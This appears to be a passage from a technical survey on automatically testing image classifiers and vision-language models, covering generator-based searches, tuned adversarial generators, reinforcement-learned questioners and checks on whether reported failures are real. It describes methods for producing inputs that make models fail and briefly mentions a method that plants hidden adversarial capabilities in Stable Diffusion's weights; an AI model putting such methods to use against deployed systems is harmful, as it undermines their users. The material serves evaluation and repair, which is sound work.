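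Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated pictures for each combination until 50 had passed a check. CLIP compared every picture with all 1,032 descriptions, and a picture passed only if its own description matched best. Some combinations needed hundreds of attempts. One combination took about 12 minutes on a single graphics processor, and the full set took about 200 hours.

Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best of many options when each one is expensive to test. A cheap model predicts the results of untested options from those already tested, and the program uses the predictions to choose what to test next. Here the best option is the one with the lowest accuracy. The cheap model was a form of linear regression called Lasso, which adds up a contribution from each attribute:

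$$\hat{a} = b + w_{\text{weather}} + w_{\text{location}} + w_{\text{time}} + w_{\text{colour}} + w_{\text{viewpoint}}$$

In this formula, â is the predicted accuracy, b is a starting value, and each w is the contribution of an attribute's value. The program first tests ten random combinations to estimate b and the contributions. Suppose, with invented figures, that b is 0.95, night lowers accuracy by 0.08, blue fur lowers it by 0.12, and nothing else affects it. The prediction for a blue dog at night is then 0.75, even if the program has never tested the two together. If no other prediction is lower, the program tests that combination next, adds the measured accuracy to its data and estimates the contributions again.

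The goal was to find the 103 combinations with the lowest accuracy, about a tenth of the total. Le Coz and colleagues say in one place that this took tests of about 300 combinations, and in another that it took about 40% of them, or some 410. At 12 minutes each, those tests would take 60 to 83 hours, instead of 200 for every combination. A genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates the worst combinations found so far, came second. A standard software-testing method, which picks a small set that covers every pair or triple of values, was hardly better than choosing at random.

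The additive formula can also make the search miss attributes that cause trouble only in combination, because their separate contributions may look harmless. For example, Stable Diffusion drew green dogs in the mountains on a rainy night mostly as cartoons, but the effect disappeared when snow replaced rain. That was a problem with the generator, but a recogniser could have a similar one. The choice of attributes matters too, because blue, green and red dogs are good for lowering accuracy but are unlikely to appear in most applications.

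*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) applies a similar search to newer models, including GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash, using scenes inside a car. A genetic algorithm varies features such as the seat belt, the luggage, the lighting and the driver's expression. It favours scenes that the model describes wrongly and that differ from earlier ones, and it reached failure rates up to ten times those of random scenes. A 3D renderer draws the pictures, so the test can check details such as whether the seat belt is on without relying on a text-to-image model to follow a prompt. However, someone has to build the car, the driver and the luggage as 3D models.

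Developers can have a language model write the list of conditions. *HiBug2* (2025) uses a GPT model to predict combinations of attributes that would make one class look like another. These predictions are untested, so developers still have to measure the failure rates.

### A person steers the search

An automatic tester can pursue failures that no user would care about. AdaVision, introduced in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023), has a person direct the testing. It retrieves real photographs from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images with text, though an image generator could be used instead.

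The user types a topic, such as "stop sign", and AdaVision retrieves matching photographs and runs the recogniser on them. The user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. CLIP represents text and pictures as lists of numbers, so the next search can combine the topic with up to three marked photographs, preferably failures. This search returns photographs that fit the topic and resemble earlier errors. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks put likely failures at the top. GPT-3 suggests further topics based on those that have produced many errors, and the user chooses which to pursue.

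Forty people with training in machine learning tried the tool in sessions of 15 to 20 minutes. Sixteen tested a large vision transformer, ViT-H/14, on bananas and brooms. Another sixteen tested Google's commercial object detector on bicycles and stop signs, and eight tested a captioning model. Each person also did a session with a plain version that searched by topic name alone. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full version. Twelve of the 40 found at least two separate weaknesses with the full version, and one did with the plain version. The weaknesses included ViT-H/14 labelling kitchen countertops as microwaves and Google's detector missing stop signs partly covered by snow.

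Gao and colleagues then compared AdaVision with Domino, an automatic tool that groups errors on an existing test set and captions each group. They took 30 topics from each tool across six kinds of object, searched for new photographs of each topic, and labelled the first 50 that fitted. The table gives average failure rates, with Domino's two versions in separate rows:

| Source of photographs | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
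|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" the object | 1.33% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet validation set | 11.47% | 23.67% |
| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.44% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.33% | 25.45% |
| AdaVision | 28.47% | 56.93% |

AdaVision's users had worked only with ViT-H/14, so the ResNet-50 column shows that the topics also apply to another model. The comparison excludes Domino's unusable topics, which made up 61.6% of one version's output and 33.3% of the other's. Some were nonsense, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal". Others made sense but didn't identify the cause of the errors. For example, ViT-H/14 failed on only 10% of new photographs that matched a Domino caption about a woman sitting on a chair and holding a broom. A person who sees that a topic doesn't produce errors can revise it immediately.

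The failures were also useful for training. Gao and colleagues trained ViT-H/14 further on 600 photographs, 20 from each of the 30 topics, and its accuracy on new photographs of those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%. Training on the same number of ordinary photographs of the six objects raised it to 82.5%, so about half the gain came from more pictures of the right classes. The AdaVision set also raised accuracy on photographs from Google Images, which had played no part in the search, from 76.7% to 90.6%. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 88.4%. Performance did not fall on contrasting topics, such as real microwaves in kitchens, so the model had not just learned to avoid the wrong answers.

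### Editing the caption and redrawing the scene

A language model can generate the variations. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a labelled picture, which a captioning model describes, for instance as "a yellow bird on a twig". A language model, LLaMA-2, lists what could change without affecting the label, proposes alternatives and rewrites the caption with a blue bird. Rewriting the whole sentence helps to avoid contradictions, such as a desert still covered in snow. ControlNet, a diffusion model that can follow an outline, then redraws the picture from the new caption and the edges of the original. The bird keeps its position and shape, and the new picture keeps the original label.

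Baresi and colleagues redrew 25 pictures from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes five times, for a total of 125,000. This took 96 hours on a graphics processor. They report these error rates:

| Recogniser | Original pictures | Redrawn pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5.26% | 53.29% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.55% | 45.47% |
| ResNet-152 | 1.47% | 42.33% |

The original error rates are hard to accept because the ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues trained got 24% of the standard test set wrong, not 2.55%. Compared with 24%, the error rate on the redrawn pictures would be about twice as high, not eighteen times.

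The human checks are also inconsistent with each other. Paid workers judged that 299 of 300 randomly chosen pictures had kept their label, but that only 82.7% of the pictures misread by ResNet-18 had. ResNet-18 misread more than half of all the pictures, so if the second figure is right, at least 9% of the whole set was invalid. A random sample of 300 should have contained nearly 30 invalid pictures, but the workers found one. Baresi and colleagues multiply the average error rate by 82.7% to get a corrected 38.9%, which is the safer figure to use. Many redrawn pictures probably do fool the recognisers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

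Retraining ResNet-18 on both the original and redrawn pictures reportedly raised accuracy by 52.27% on the redrawn pictures and 20.19% on the originals. The second gain is impossible if the original error rate was 5.26%, because accuracy could then rise by at most 5.26 points.

Results from a driving test are easier to reconcile. The recogniser assigned every pixel of a simulated street scene to a class, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. Baresi and colleagues scored the overlap between its regions and the true ones. After retraining, the score rose from 72.45% to 80.32% on redrawn scenes and from 85.32% to 88.76% on the originals. The score for pedestrians rose the most, from 38% to 62%. But workers agreed on only 13 redrawn scenes with pedestrians, and in two of those the redrawing had not preserved the pedestrians. If that is typical, some of the recogniser's apparent errors were correct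 answers.

*DILLEMA* generates variations without regard to which ones fooled the recogniser. *SafeFix* (2025), by contrast, looks for rare attributes with a high error rate, generates pictures that show them, and adds only the validated ones to the training set.

### Newer image generators and vision-language models

Recent image-editing tools can change one detail of a photograph on request, and researchers have used them to test vision-language models. *EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) bases its edits on the model's own explanation. In one example, a model identifies a racket and cites its strings. An editing tool replaces the strings with a solid surface, like that of a paddle, and the tester asks the question again. The model gives the same answer and still mentions strings.

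The benchmark contains 300 pairs of images and questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations. FLUX.2 or Gemini 3 Pro Image makes the edits. A program then checks that enough pixels changed around the target object and not too many elsewhere. The tester retries a failed edit once and discards it if it fails again. A language model judges whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited picture, and the model under test passes only if both do.

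Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of six models, at 0.60, and Gemma3-27B had the lowest, at 0.44. Faulty recognition accounts for only part of the shortfall from a perfect score. After a single edit, 71% of Gemini's answers fitted the picture but only 61% of its explanations did. Gemini's score fell from 0.60 to 0.54 when GPT-5.2 replaced Qwen3-235B in choosing what to edit and judging the replies, with the same image editor. Changing the editor moved the score by only about 0.01. Ding and colleagues selected questions that would be sensitive to edits, so the scores do not measure failure rates for ordinary questions.

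Pictures from better generators still need to be checked. *FineGRAIN* (2025) lists 27 ways text-to-image models depart from their prompts and tests five models for these errors, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. FLUX Kontext, the editor used in *SafetyPairs* (2025), also failed to follow some instructions, so the researchers asked a second model roughly five yes-or-no questions about each picture to check what should have changed and what should have stayed the same. Even with filters, a tester can report too many failures. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026) confirmed only 81.7% of the candidate failures that *VLTest*, which edits latent codes and questions together, found in eight vision-language models.

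### What a description leaves out

A description in words is easy to test. A developer who suspects that any plant would confuse the recogniser as much as a flower does can check by changing one word of the prompt. Wiles and colleagues tested a variation of this kind with the Persian cats. Their automatic search had led to a prompt with a green background, which raised the failure rate to 0.64%. When they tried a cat walking in the snow instead, the rate rose to 8.15%, with five times as many cats labelled as snow leopards. The search had missed this more serious weakness, probably because a prompt that asks only for a Persian cat seldom produces one in the snow.

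The generator's biases also distort what the search finds. About one crayfish in 10,000 is blue in nature, but 9% of the crayfish Imagen generated were, so a tester could easily report a weakness on blue crayfish that hardly matters. The generator can also underproduce rare scenes. ImageNet contains a photograph of a lawnmower falling from the sky, but a generator asked for a lawnmower will almost never produce such an image.

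Some errors are hard to describe in words. ResNet-50 classified a crayfish in one of Imagen's pictures as a chain-link fence, and Wiles and colleagues say the reason is obvious from the picture. The caption described the crayfish as orange, very detailed and facing the camera, with two antennae. New pictures generated from that caption may not repeat whatever caused the error, so the failure rate may not rise, in which case the tester would drop the description.

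## Training the tester on the recogniser's mistakes

Song and colleagues' search starts from scratch for every picture and leaves the generator unchanged. A tester can instead update its own weights after each of the recogniser's errors, and so keep what it learns. It can then produce further failures with little computation, and adapt when developers repair the recogniser. But the same training can lead it to draw pictures that no longer match their labels, or to keep producing one kind of failure.

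### Tuning a generator against a classifier

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, took a GAN that draws handwritten digits on request and continued its training against a fixed classifier. The GAN's ordinary loss, L_real, falls as its pictures become harder to tell from real ones. They added a second loss. If f_c(x) is the classifier's score for class c on picture x, and y is the digit requested from the generator, then

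$$L_{\text{fool}} = f_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x)$$

Suppose the generator draws a 3, and the classifier gives "3" a score of 7, "8" a score of 4, and every other digit a score below 4. The loss is 7 − 4 = 3, and it becomes negative if a wrong digit outscores "3". The gradient passes back through the classifier to the generator's weights, so this tester also needs access to the classifier's weights.

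Simply adding the two losses ruined the training. Each loss has a gradient, and Dunn and colleagues measured how far the two gradients agreed:

$$\frac{\nabla L_{\text{real}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{fool}}}{\|\nabla L_{\text{real}}\| \, \|\nabla L_{\text{fool}}\|}$$

This number is 1 if both losses would change the weights in the same direction, 0 if the changes are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. When a generator was trained from scratch on both losses, the number drifted towards −1. This is plausible because the classifier labels most clear digits correctly, so a change that makes it fail will often make the digit look less real.

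They made three changes. First, they trained the generator on realism alone until it drew good digits, and only then added the second loss. The generator was therefore already drawing realistic pictures when the second loss was added, and there may be similar pictures that the recogniser misreads. The gradients of the two losses also conflicted much less.

The second change was to stop rewarding the generator for making a misread picture even more badly misread. Dunn and colleagues multiplied the losses after passing each through a function s:

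$$L = s(L_{\text{real}}) \cdot s(L_{\text{fool}}), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & \text{if } l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & \text{if } l > 0 \end{cases}$$

Moving L_fool from 3 to 0 lowers s from 5 to 2. Moving it from −3 to −6, when the classifier is already wrong, lowers s only from 1.05 to 1.00.

Even then, the share of misread pictures quickly rose to almost 100% and the pictures became noticeably unrealistic. The third change was to choose the loss at random at each training step. The main experiments used the combined loss with a probability of 0.1 and the realism loss alone otherwise. A higher probability produces more errors but worse pictures.

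### Did the pictures still show the right digit?

Dunn and colleagues tuned generators against five classifiers certified to withstand small pixel changes. Paid workers labelled pictures made for one of them, the Kolter and Wong classifier that Song and colleagues had also tested. When the classifier misread a picture, the workers saw the requested digit 80% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary, uncertified classifier.

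These percentages are not failure rates, and neither are those from Song and colleagues. The 80% is somewhat below the 88.8% they reported for the same classifier, but better than the 66% for the same generator before tuning. The untuned generator also produced misread pictures far less often. The few misread pictures that an untuned generator produces are probably more often badly drawn.

Workers could often tell the generated pictures from real ones. When asked to find the one generated digit among nine real ones, they succeeded about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Dunn and colleagues count any recognisable picture as a valid test, even if it looks unrealistic, which is a looser rule than Song and colleagues use.

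The advantage of a tuned generator is speed. It makes a picture in one pass, while the earlier search needs 100 to 500 steps, each running forwards and backwards through two networks. Dunn and colleagues put the speedup at 400 to 2,000 times. This figure excludes the time spent on tuning, so the overall saving depends on how many pictures the developer needs.

They also tried each generator's pictures on the other classifiers. One certified classifier misread between 48% and 68% of the pictures made to fool each of the others, while the others misread at most 9.4% of the pictures made to fool it. How often a picture that fools one classifier also fools another may therefore depend more on the classifiers than on the tester.

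For ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues started with BigGAN, then the best generator for those photographs, and tuned it against a ResNet-152 classifier. Within 40 gradient steps, the classifier's prediction differed from the intended label for over 99% of the generated pictures. Training BigGAN itself had taken about 100,000 steps. However, they did not have people check the labels, so it is unknown how many of these mismatches were real classifier errors.

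In runs that aimed at a chosen wrong answer, the pictures' Inception Score typically fell from 70 to about 12, which gives some reason to doubt that they still showed their intended subjects. The score is high when a standard classifier labels the pictures confidently and they cover many classes. Part of the fall could have come from the attack itself, if that classifier made the same mistakes as the ResNet-152, but pictures that had lost their subject would also lower the score.

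These generators are now old, but *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a similar method for Stable Diffusion. The method changes Stable Diffusion's weights so that it produces ordinary-looking pictures that an ImageNet classifier misclassifies.

### Thirty rounds of retraining

If a developer trains the classifier on the tester's pictures, the tester may run out of failures. Dunn and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a contest that ran in rounds:

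1. Start from the pretrained generator and tune it against the current classifier for 5,000 steps.
2. Generate 80,000 pictures and add them, with the digits requested as their labels, to the classifier's training data.
3. Train the classifier on everything collected so far until its accuracy is almost 100%.
4. Return the generator to its pretrained state and begin the next round.

In the first few rounds, the classifier misclassified over 80% of the pictures from each newly tuned generator. The rate was still over 80% after 30 rounds, when the training data had grown by about 2.4 million pictures. The classifier correctly classified nearly all the earlier pictures, but tuning a generator for another 5,000 steps still produced new ones that it misclassified. A classifier's high score on past failures is therefore poor evidence that a tester will find no new ones.

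The 80% figure needs more caution because people did not check any labels in this experiment. If they had confirmed 80% of the misread pictures, as in the earlier test, about 64% of all the pictures would have been real errors. The true share could well be lower, because the tuning used the combined loss in 40% of steps instead of 10%, which favours deception over realism.

Wrong labels could also have distorted the contest. Whenever the generator drew an 8 after a request for a 3, the classifier learned to call that 8 a "3". Some of the later errors in the contest may therefore come from training that was meant to correct the classifier.

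Thirty rounds against one kind of classifier cannot establish Dunn and colleagues' view that an unrestricted generator is unlikely ever to run out of new attacks. The contest also does not show that retraining was useless. The generator had full access to the classifier and the same 5,000 steps in every round, so the result does not measure how often the retrained classifier would misread digits written by people or generated by a tester with less access.

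Dunn and colleagues ran a similar contest with the search by Song and colleagues, and the classifier soon learned to resist it. They attribute the difference to the search's generator, which stays fixed, so the search finds no more failures once the classifier reads that generator's pictures correctly. The explanation is reasonable, but the conditions also differed. The classifier trained on newly found failures at each of 300 steps against the search, but it received new failures from the tuned generator only once per round, and the generator then had 5,000 steps to adapt.

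### Repairing groups of errors

A developer may only want to fix the faults that a tester has found, and *Defuse* (Slack, Rauschmayr and Kenthapadi, 2021) presents a tool for this. Its generator is an autoencoder trained on the classifier's training pictures, and the classifier's errors do not change the generator's weights.

*Defuse* slightly changes the code of each training picture and keeps the resulting pictures that the classifier labels differently from the original. It then groups these apparent errors by their codes. One group of handwritten digits contained thin 6s that the classifier labelled as 1s, and one group of traffic signs contained 50 km/h signs that it labelled as 80 km/h.

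Grouping kept labelling cheap because the five paid workers had to label only ten pictures from each group. If the classifier was wrong on more than half of them, the researchers counted the group as a fault and applied its majority label to every picture drawn from it. The researchers labelled the traffic signs themselves because that task needs specialist knowledge.

They generated 256 pictures from each faulty group for training and another 256 for testing. The classifier then trained on its original data D and the new failures D_f together, with λ setting the weight of the failures:

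$$L = L(D) + \lambda L(D_f)$$

The table gives accuracy before and after this repair.

| Pictures | Faulty groups | Accuracy on those groups | Accuracy on the ordinary test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 19 | 29.1% → 96.4% | 98.3% → 99.1% |
| House numbers | 6 | 31.2% → 99.9% | 93.2% → 92.8% |
| German traffic signs | 8 | 27.8% → 85.6% | 98.7% → 97.7% |

Training on individually labelled errors, without grouping them, raised accuracy on the same test pictures to only 58.3% for handwritten digits and 65.4% for house numbers. Grouping seems to help because it supplies many examples of each fault. However, repairing the traffic-sign classifier raised its error rate on ordinary signs from 1.3% to 2.3%.

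The gains on the faulty groups depend partly on how similar the test pictures were to the training pictures. For house numbers and traffic signs, Slack and colleagues set the variation within each group very low so that all its pictures would share one label. The 99.9% may therefore come from testing on pictures that are almost copies of those used in the repair. They allowed much more variation for handwritten digits, which makes the 96.4% better evidence.

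Some of the pictures in the faulty groups were also unclear to people. For house numbers, an average of 66.6% of workers chose the majority label for pictures in these groups, compared with 83.2% for the other suspected errors.

Slack and colleagues did not run a new search on the repaired classifiers. Their results are compatible with those of Dunn and colleagues, since a classifier can learn to read thin 6s while a newly tuned tester finds other images that the classifier misreads. A developer who knows that thin 6s turn up in practice has good reason to make the repair, but it offers much less protection against an attacker who can keep adapting.

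### A questioner that learns from right and wrong answers

A vision-language model can also fail because of the question it is asked. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a tester that writes questions about existing photographs. The tester learns by reinforcement learning from a reward calculated after each answer, so it does not need the target model's weights.

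The set-up has three vision-language models. The questioner is the tester and the only one whose weights change. The target is the recogniser under test. The verifier is the true-label judge, which decides whether each question is valid and whether the target's answer is correct. A valid question must be grammatical, stand alone, ask only one thing, be impossible to answer without the image and have one clear answer.

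The reward for a question is

$$R = \lambda_{\text{scale}}\,(\delta_{\text{emb}} + \delta_{\text{ifreq}})\,V\,(1 - C) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{penalty}}\,(1 - V)$$

V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The two λs are scaling factors. The δs measure how different the question is from earlier ones:

$$\delta_{\text{emb}} = 1 - \max_{q'} \cos(e(q), e(q')), \qquad \delta_{\text{ifreq}} = \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

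Here e(q) is a list of numbers representing the meaning of question q. The program compares it with the list for every earlier question q′ that the target got wrong about the same photograph, and the cosine is 1 when two questions have the same meaning. The second score depends on n, the number of questions already recorded across all the photographs that begin with the same two words as q.

Suppose the most similar earlier failure has a cosine of 0.6 and four recorded questions begin with "How many". A new "How many" question then has diversity scores of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. With both scaling factors at 1, the possible rewards are:

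| Question | Target's answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Wrong | (0.4 + 0.2) × 1 × 1 − 0 = 0.6 |
| Valid | Right | (0.4 + 0.2) × 1 × 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Invalid | Either | 0 − 1 = −1 |

If the questioner asks much the same question later, it earns less, because both scores will have fallen.

The training method, GRPO, compares several of the questioner's attempts at the same photograph. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, within limits that stop the questioner from changing too fast. In a simplified group of four attempts with one question each and rewards of 0.6, 0, 0 and −1, the average is −0.1 and the advantages are about 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and −1.6. The two questions that the target answered correctly, which earned 0, become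 slightly more likely because the invalid attempt's −1 pulled the average below zero.

Jain and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from COCO, an established collection of everyday scenes, and the questioner wrote two questions about each. Only the questions were new, so the experiment does not show how the targets handle unfamiliar pictures. The targets were Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which is small for a vision-language model in 2026. The verifier was a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

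### How much did the training add?

In the main experiment, the questioner and the target both started as Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Jain and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with four simpler ways of generating questions. The first was to prompt the untrained questioner, and the second was to train it on questions from existing benchmarks of known weaknesses. The third, expert iteration, retrained it for five rounds on its own questions that had made the target fail. The fourth was ConMe, an earlier prompting method that writes a second set of questions based on the target's first answers.

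| Questioner | Valid questions | Failure rate on valid questions | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.73% | 32.20% | 0.30 | 109 |
| Trained on benchmarks | 83.86% | 37.02% | 0.23 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.37% | 38.36% | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.63% | 39.89% | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.44% | 47.58% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Benchmarks, then reinforcement learning | 86.70% | 50.73% | 0.57 | 109 |

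The untrained questioner found a failure with almost a third of its valid questions, so the target was weak to begin with. For every 100 questions written, valid or not, the untrained questioner produced about 27 failures, and the one trained with reinforcement learning produced about 40. Expert iteration is the most informative comparison with reinforcement learning because it used the same verifier and also learned from the target's errors. It raised the failure rate by only six percentage points, and its questions became more alike.

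A language model sorted the questions by the skills needed to answer them, and the last column counts skills with more than 20 questions. Jain and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning found "16% more failures than the best baseline", but the numbers they cite, 126 and 109, are counts of skills. The failure rate was 19% higher than ConMe's. Eleven skills appeared only with reinforcement learning, including spotting damage and tracing how connectors join, and the target failed on about half of those questions. Six skills appeared only with the simpler methods, and the target failed on about 28% of those questions.

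The questions also changed during training. Early ones named an object and asked something direct about it. Later ones described the object by its texture or position, so the target first had to work out which object was meant. One asked for the traffic light immediately to the left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A question like that may break the verifier's rule against combining several parts. The target may also answer it wrongly because it misunderstands the question, even if it sees the picture correctly.

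Jain and colleagues calculated the results in the table with Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training. They also had five paid workers check each question in a sample. The workers agreed with Gemini on 80% of 2,000 questions when judging validity, and on 75% of 1,200 when judging whether the target had failed.

The 80% agreement is not far above chance. If Gemini and the workers had each called 83% of the questions valid at random, they would have agreed 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²). Random agreement on failures would be nearer 50%, so the 75% agreement there is better evidence. But because they disagreed on one failure in four, a rate such as 47.58% is approximate. The ranking of the methods could still be right if Gemini's errors affect them equally, and Jain and colleagues report that the human judgments support the gains.

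### Paying for variety

Reinforcement learning had made the language-model tester of Perez and colleagues repeat itself, and Jain and colleagues found the same tendency when they removed parts of their reward:

| Reward | Valid questions | Failure rate | Variety of openings | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity scores | 89.67% | 66.70% | 0.16 | 108 |
| Meaning score only | 87.18% | 56.54% | 0.19 | 118 |
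| Both scores | 83.44% | 47.58% | 0.53 | 126 |
| Both scores, no penalty for invalid questions | 75.82% | 47.47% | 0.56 | 123 |

Without the diversity scores, the questioner made the target fail two times out of three, largely by repeating a few templates such as "How many". The meaning score alone did not prevent this repetition, since questions about chairs and questions about windows differ in meaning even if both ask for a count. Adding the score for opening words prevented it but lowered the failure rate by nine points.

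Small changes to that score affect the results. When the program compared only the first word of each question, the variety of openings fell back to 0.16 and the failure rate rose to 63.98%. Comparing four words also produced less variety than comparing two. When the questioner asked four questions per photograph instead of one, it tested 137 skills instead of 78, and the failure rate fell from 49.41% to 42.79%, probably because the easy failures in a photograph soon run out.

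The failure rate ranged from 43% to 67% across these runs, even though the target and the photographs stayed the same. The rate therefore depends on the tester's reward as well as the target. A developer can use it to compare targets only if the testers had the same reward and training.

### Failures on other models

Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger questioners and targets. The table shows failure rates for reinforcement learning, with those for expert iteration in brackets.

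| Questioner | Target: Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Target: Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Target: Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.58% (38.36%) | 44.55% (28.73%) | 29.37% (23.67%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.33% (40.69%) | 54.25% (31.46%) | 38.97% (26.76%) |

A larger questioner found more failures in every target, and the newest target failed least. With the 7B questioner, the 7B target failed more often than the 3B one, which contradicts Jain and colleagues' claim that larger targets always fail less.

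These results suggest that all three targets share some weaknesses. With the 3B questioner, each target failed on about half of the questions about signs and logos. On questions about fine differences, however, the failure rate was 58.2% for the 3B target and 12.2% for the 8B target. The results do not show that a questioner trained on one target works on another, because each pairing probably had its own trained questioner. The share of valid questions differs between targets, and a question's validity does not depend on which model answers it, so the targets must have been asked different questions.

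*FuzzingRL* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer directly. Its questioner, a Qwen2.5-VL-7B model, also writes questions about COCO photographs. The questions test 24 abilities, such as counting and reading text, and come in eight styles, such as negation or an added hypothetical. The questioner writes questions in several styles for each photograph and ability. GPT-4o marks the target's answers, and a person decides the uncertain cases. Training then makes the questioner more likely to write questions like those the target got wrong than like those it got right.

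After four rounds, the accuracy of the target, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. Xu and colleagues then put questions from the trained questioner to five other models, without selecting them by the result. People marked the answers:

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 21.29% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.22% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 30.42% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 32.55% |

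The failures carried over to the other models, though at lower rates than the original target's 34.47%. Human participants answered every question correctly. Training the tester further kept raising the target's failure rate, but the other models' rates levelled off after about four rounds and sometimes fell. A tester trained for longer specialises more in one model's mistakes. Most of these models are at least a generation old.

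Training may have added less than Xu and colleagues suggest. In their main comparison, GPT-4o has a failure rate of 34.47% on the trained questioner's questions and 7.59% on questions it wrote itself. But 34.47% is exactly the rate they report for the original target, and GPT-4o's rate in their transfer test is 16.14%. If 16.14% is the right figure, a much larger model without this training came close to it. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, prompted with examples of the eight styles, reached 14.67% on GPT-4o. The small trained questioner would still take less compute to run.

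Models sometimes changed their answer when a question said "closer to the camera" instead of "closer to you". They tended to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions, and their counts became unreliable above about five objects. They also often gave a wrong total when asked how many cars there would be if 20 were added.

### Training both models

Dunn and colleagues reset the generator after each round of their contest. Several recent projects instead let both models keep what they have learned, to improve the recogniser by training it on inputs the tester invents.

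He, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VisPlay*, make two copies of one vision-language model, a questioner and an answerer, and train them in turn on photographs without labels. With no verifier to supply correct answers, the answerer attempts each question several times and its most common answer becomes the label. If c is the share of attempts that gave that answer, the questioner's reward is

$$r = 1 - |2c - 1|$$

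minus a penalty when many of its questions about the photograph are near-duplicates. A question on which five of ten attempts agree earns 1, and one on which nine agree earns 0.2. The questioner therefore looks for questions that leave the answerer undecided. If the answerer gives the same wrong answer every time, c is 1 and the reward is 0, so this contest passes over the confident mistakes that a tester for safety would most need to find.

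*EvoVid* (2026) describes a similar contest for questions about videos. Both projects tested the original model and the answerer from the third round on questions from each round:

| Accuracy on questions from | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *VisPlay*: original model | 39.0% | 37.5% | 36.0% |
| *VisPlay*: third-round answerer | 49.0% | 47.5% | 45.0% |
| *EvoVid*: original model | 33.0% | 19.0% | 13.5% |
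| *EvoVid*: third-round answerer | 38.0% | 24.5% | 22.0% |

In both *VisPlay* and *EvoVid*, the questions became harder each round, and training made the answerer better at every round's questions. In *VisPlay*, the original model scored 39.0% on the first round's questions, and the third-round answerer scored 45.0% on the third round's. In *EvoVid*, the same comparison shows a drop from 33.0% to 22.0%, because the questions got harder faster than the answerer improved. Other models supplied the reference answers, so the exact percentages depend on those models being right.

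He and colleagues also estimated the accuracy of the labels that the answerer trained on. It fell from 72% in the first round to 65% in the second and 61% in the third. Labels get worse as questions get harder if they come only from the model that is getting those questions wrong. The answerer's accuracy still rose, but running more rounds would need a better source of labels.

The questions that cause the most failures may not be the best ones to train on. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) describes a contest that discards every question the answerer always gets right or always gets wrong. It discards them because GRPO, the training method, learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same question. If all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question provides no training signal.

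*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests how the difficulty of questions affects training. The researchers sorted types of question into thirds by how often a 2-billion-parameter model answered them correctly, and trained the model on each third separately. Its average accuracy on ten benchmarks was 60.8% after training on the easy third, 62.4% on the middle and 61.1% on the hard. The differences are small, but they favour questions that the model sometimes gets right. Choosing the questions again as the model improved brought no gain (62.3%). However, these questions came from fixed templates, so the experiment does not show whether a tester that keeps learning would have found better ones.

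## Checking that a reported failure is real

When a tester asks a generator to draw a 5, for example, the new picture has no label, and the generator may have drawn something else. If the recogniser answers "6", the tester reports a failure, but the recogniser may be right.

Most software can reject inputs that make no sense. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, give the example of a square-root function that raises an error when given a negative number. An animal classifier, by contrast, returns the name of an animal even when given a picture of a car. Riccio and Tonella therefore count an input as valid only if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the available labels. A valid input can still have the wrong label, for example if a tester of a digit classifier asked for a 5 and got a clear 6.

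### How a failure can be false

A reported failure may have nothing to do with how well the recogniser reads real pictures:

- The generator drew the wrong thing. The tester asked for a fly, the generator drew a bee, and the recogniser correctly answered "bee".
- The picture is ambiguous. If people cannot tell whether a digit is a 4 or a 9, neither answer is wrong.
- The judge made a mistake, for instance by rejecting "sofa" because the reference answer was "couch".
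- The recogniser reacted to traces of synthesis, such as an odd texture that the generator leaves on its pictures. It did misread the picture, but it might read a photograph of the same scene correctly.

Even a small share of badly drawn pictures can swamp the real failures. Suppose a recogniser misreads 1% of the pictures that show what the tester requested. Another 2% of the generator's pictures show something else, and the recogniser reads those by their actual content. If g is the share of wrong pictures and e is the true failure rate, the tester reports

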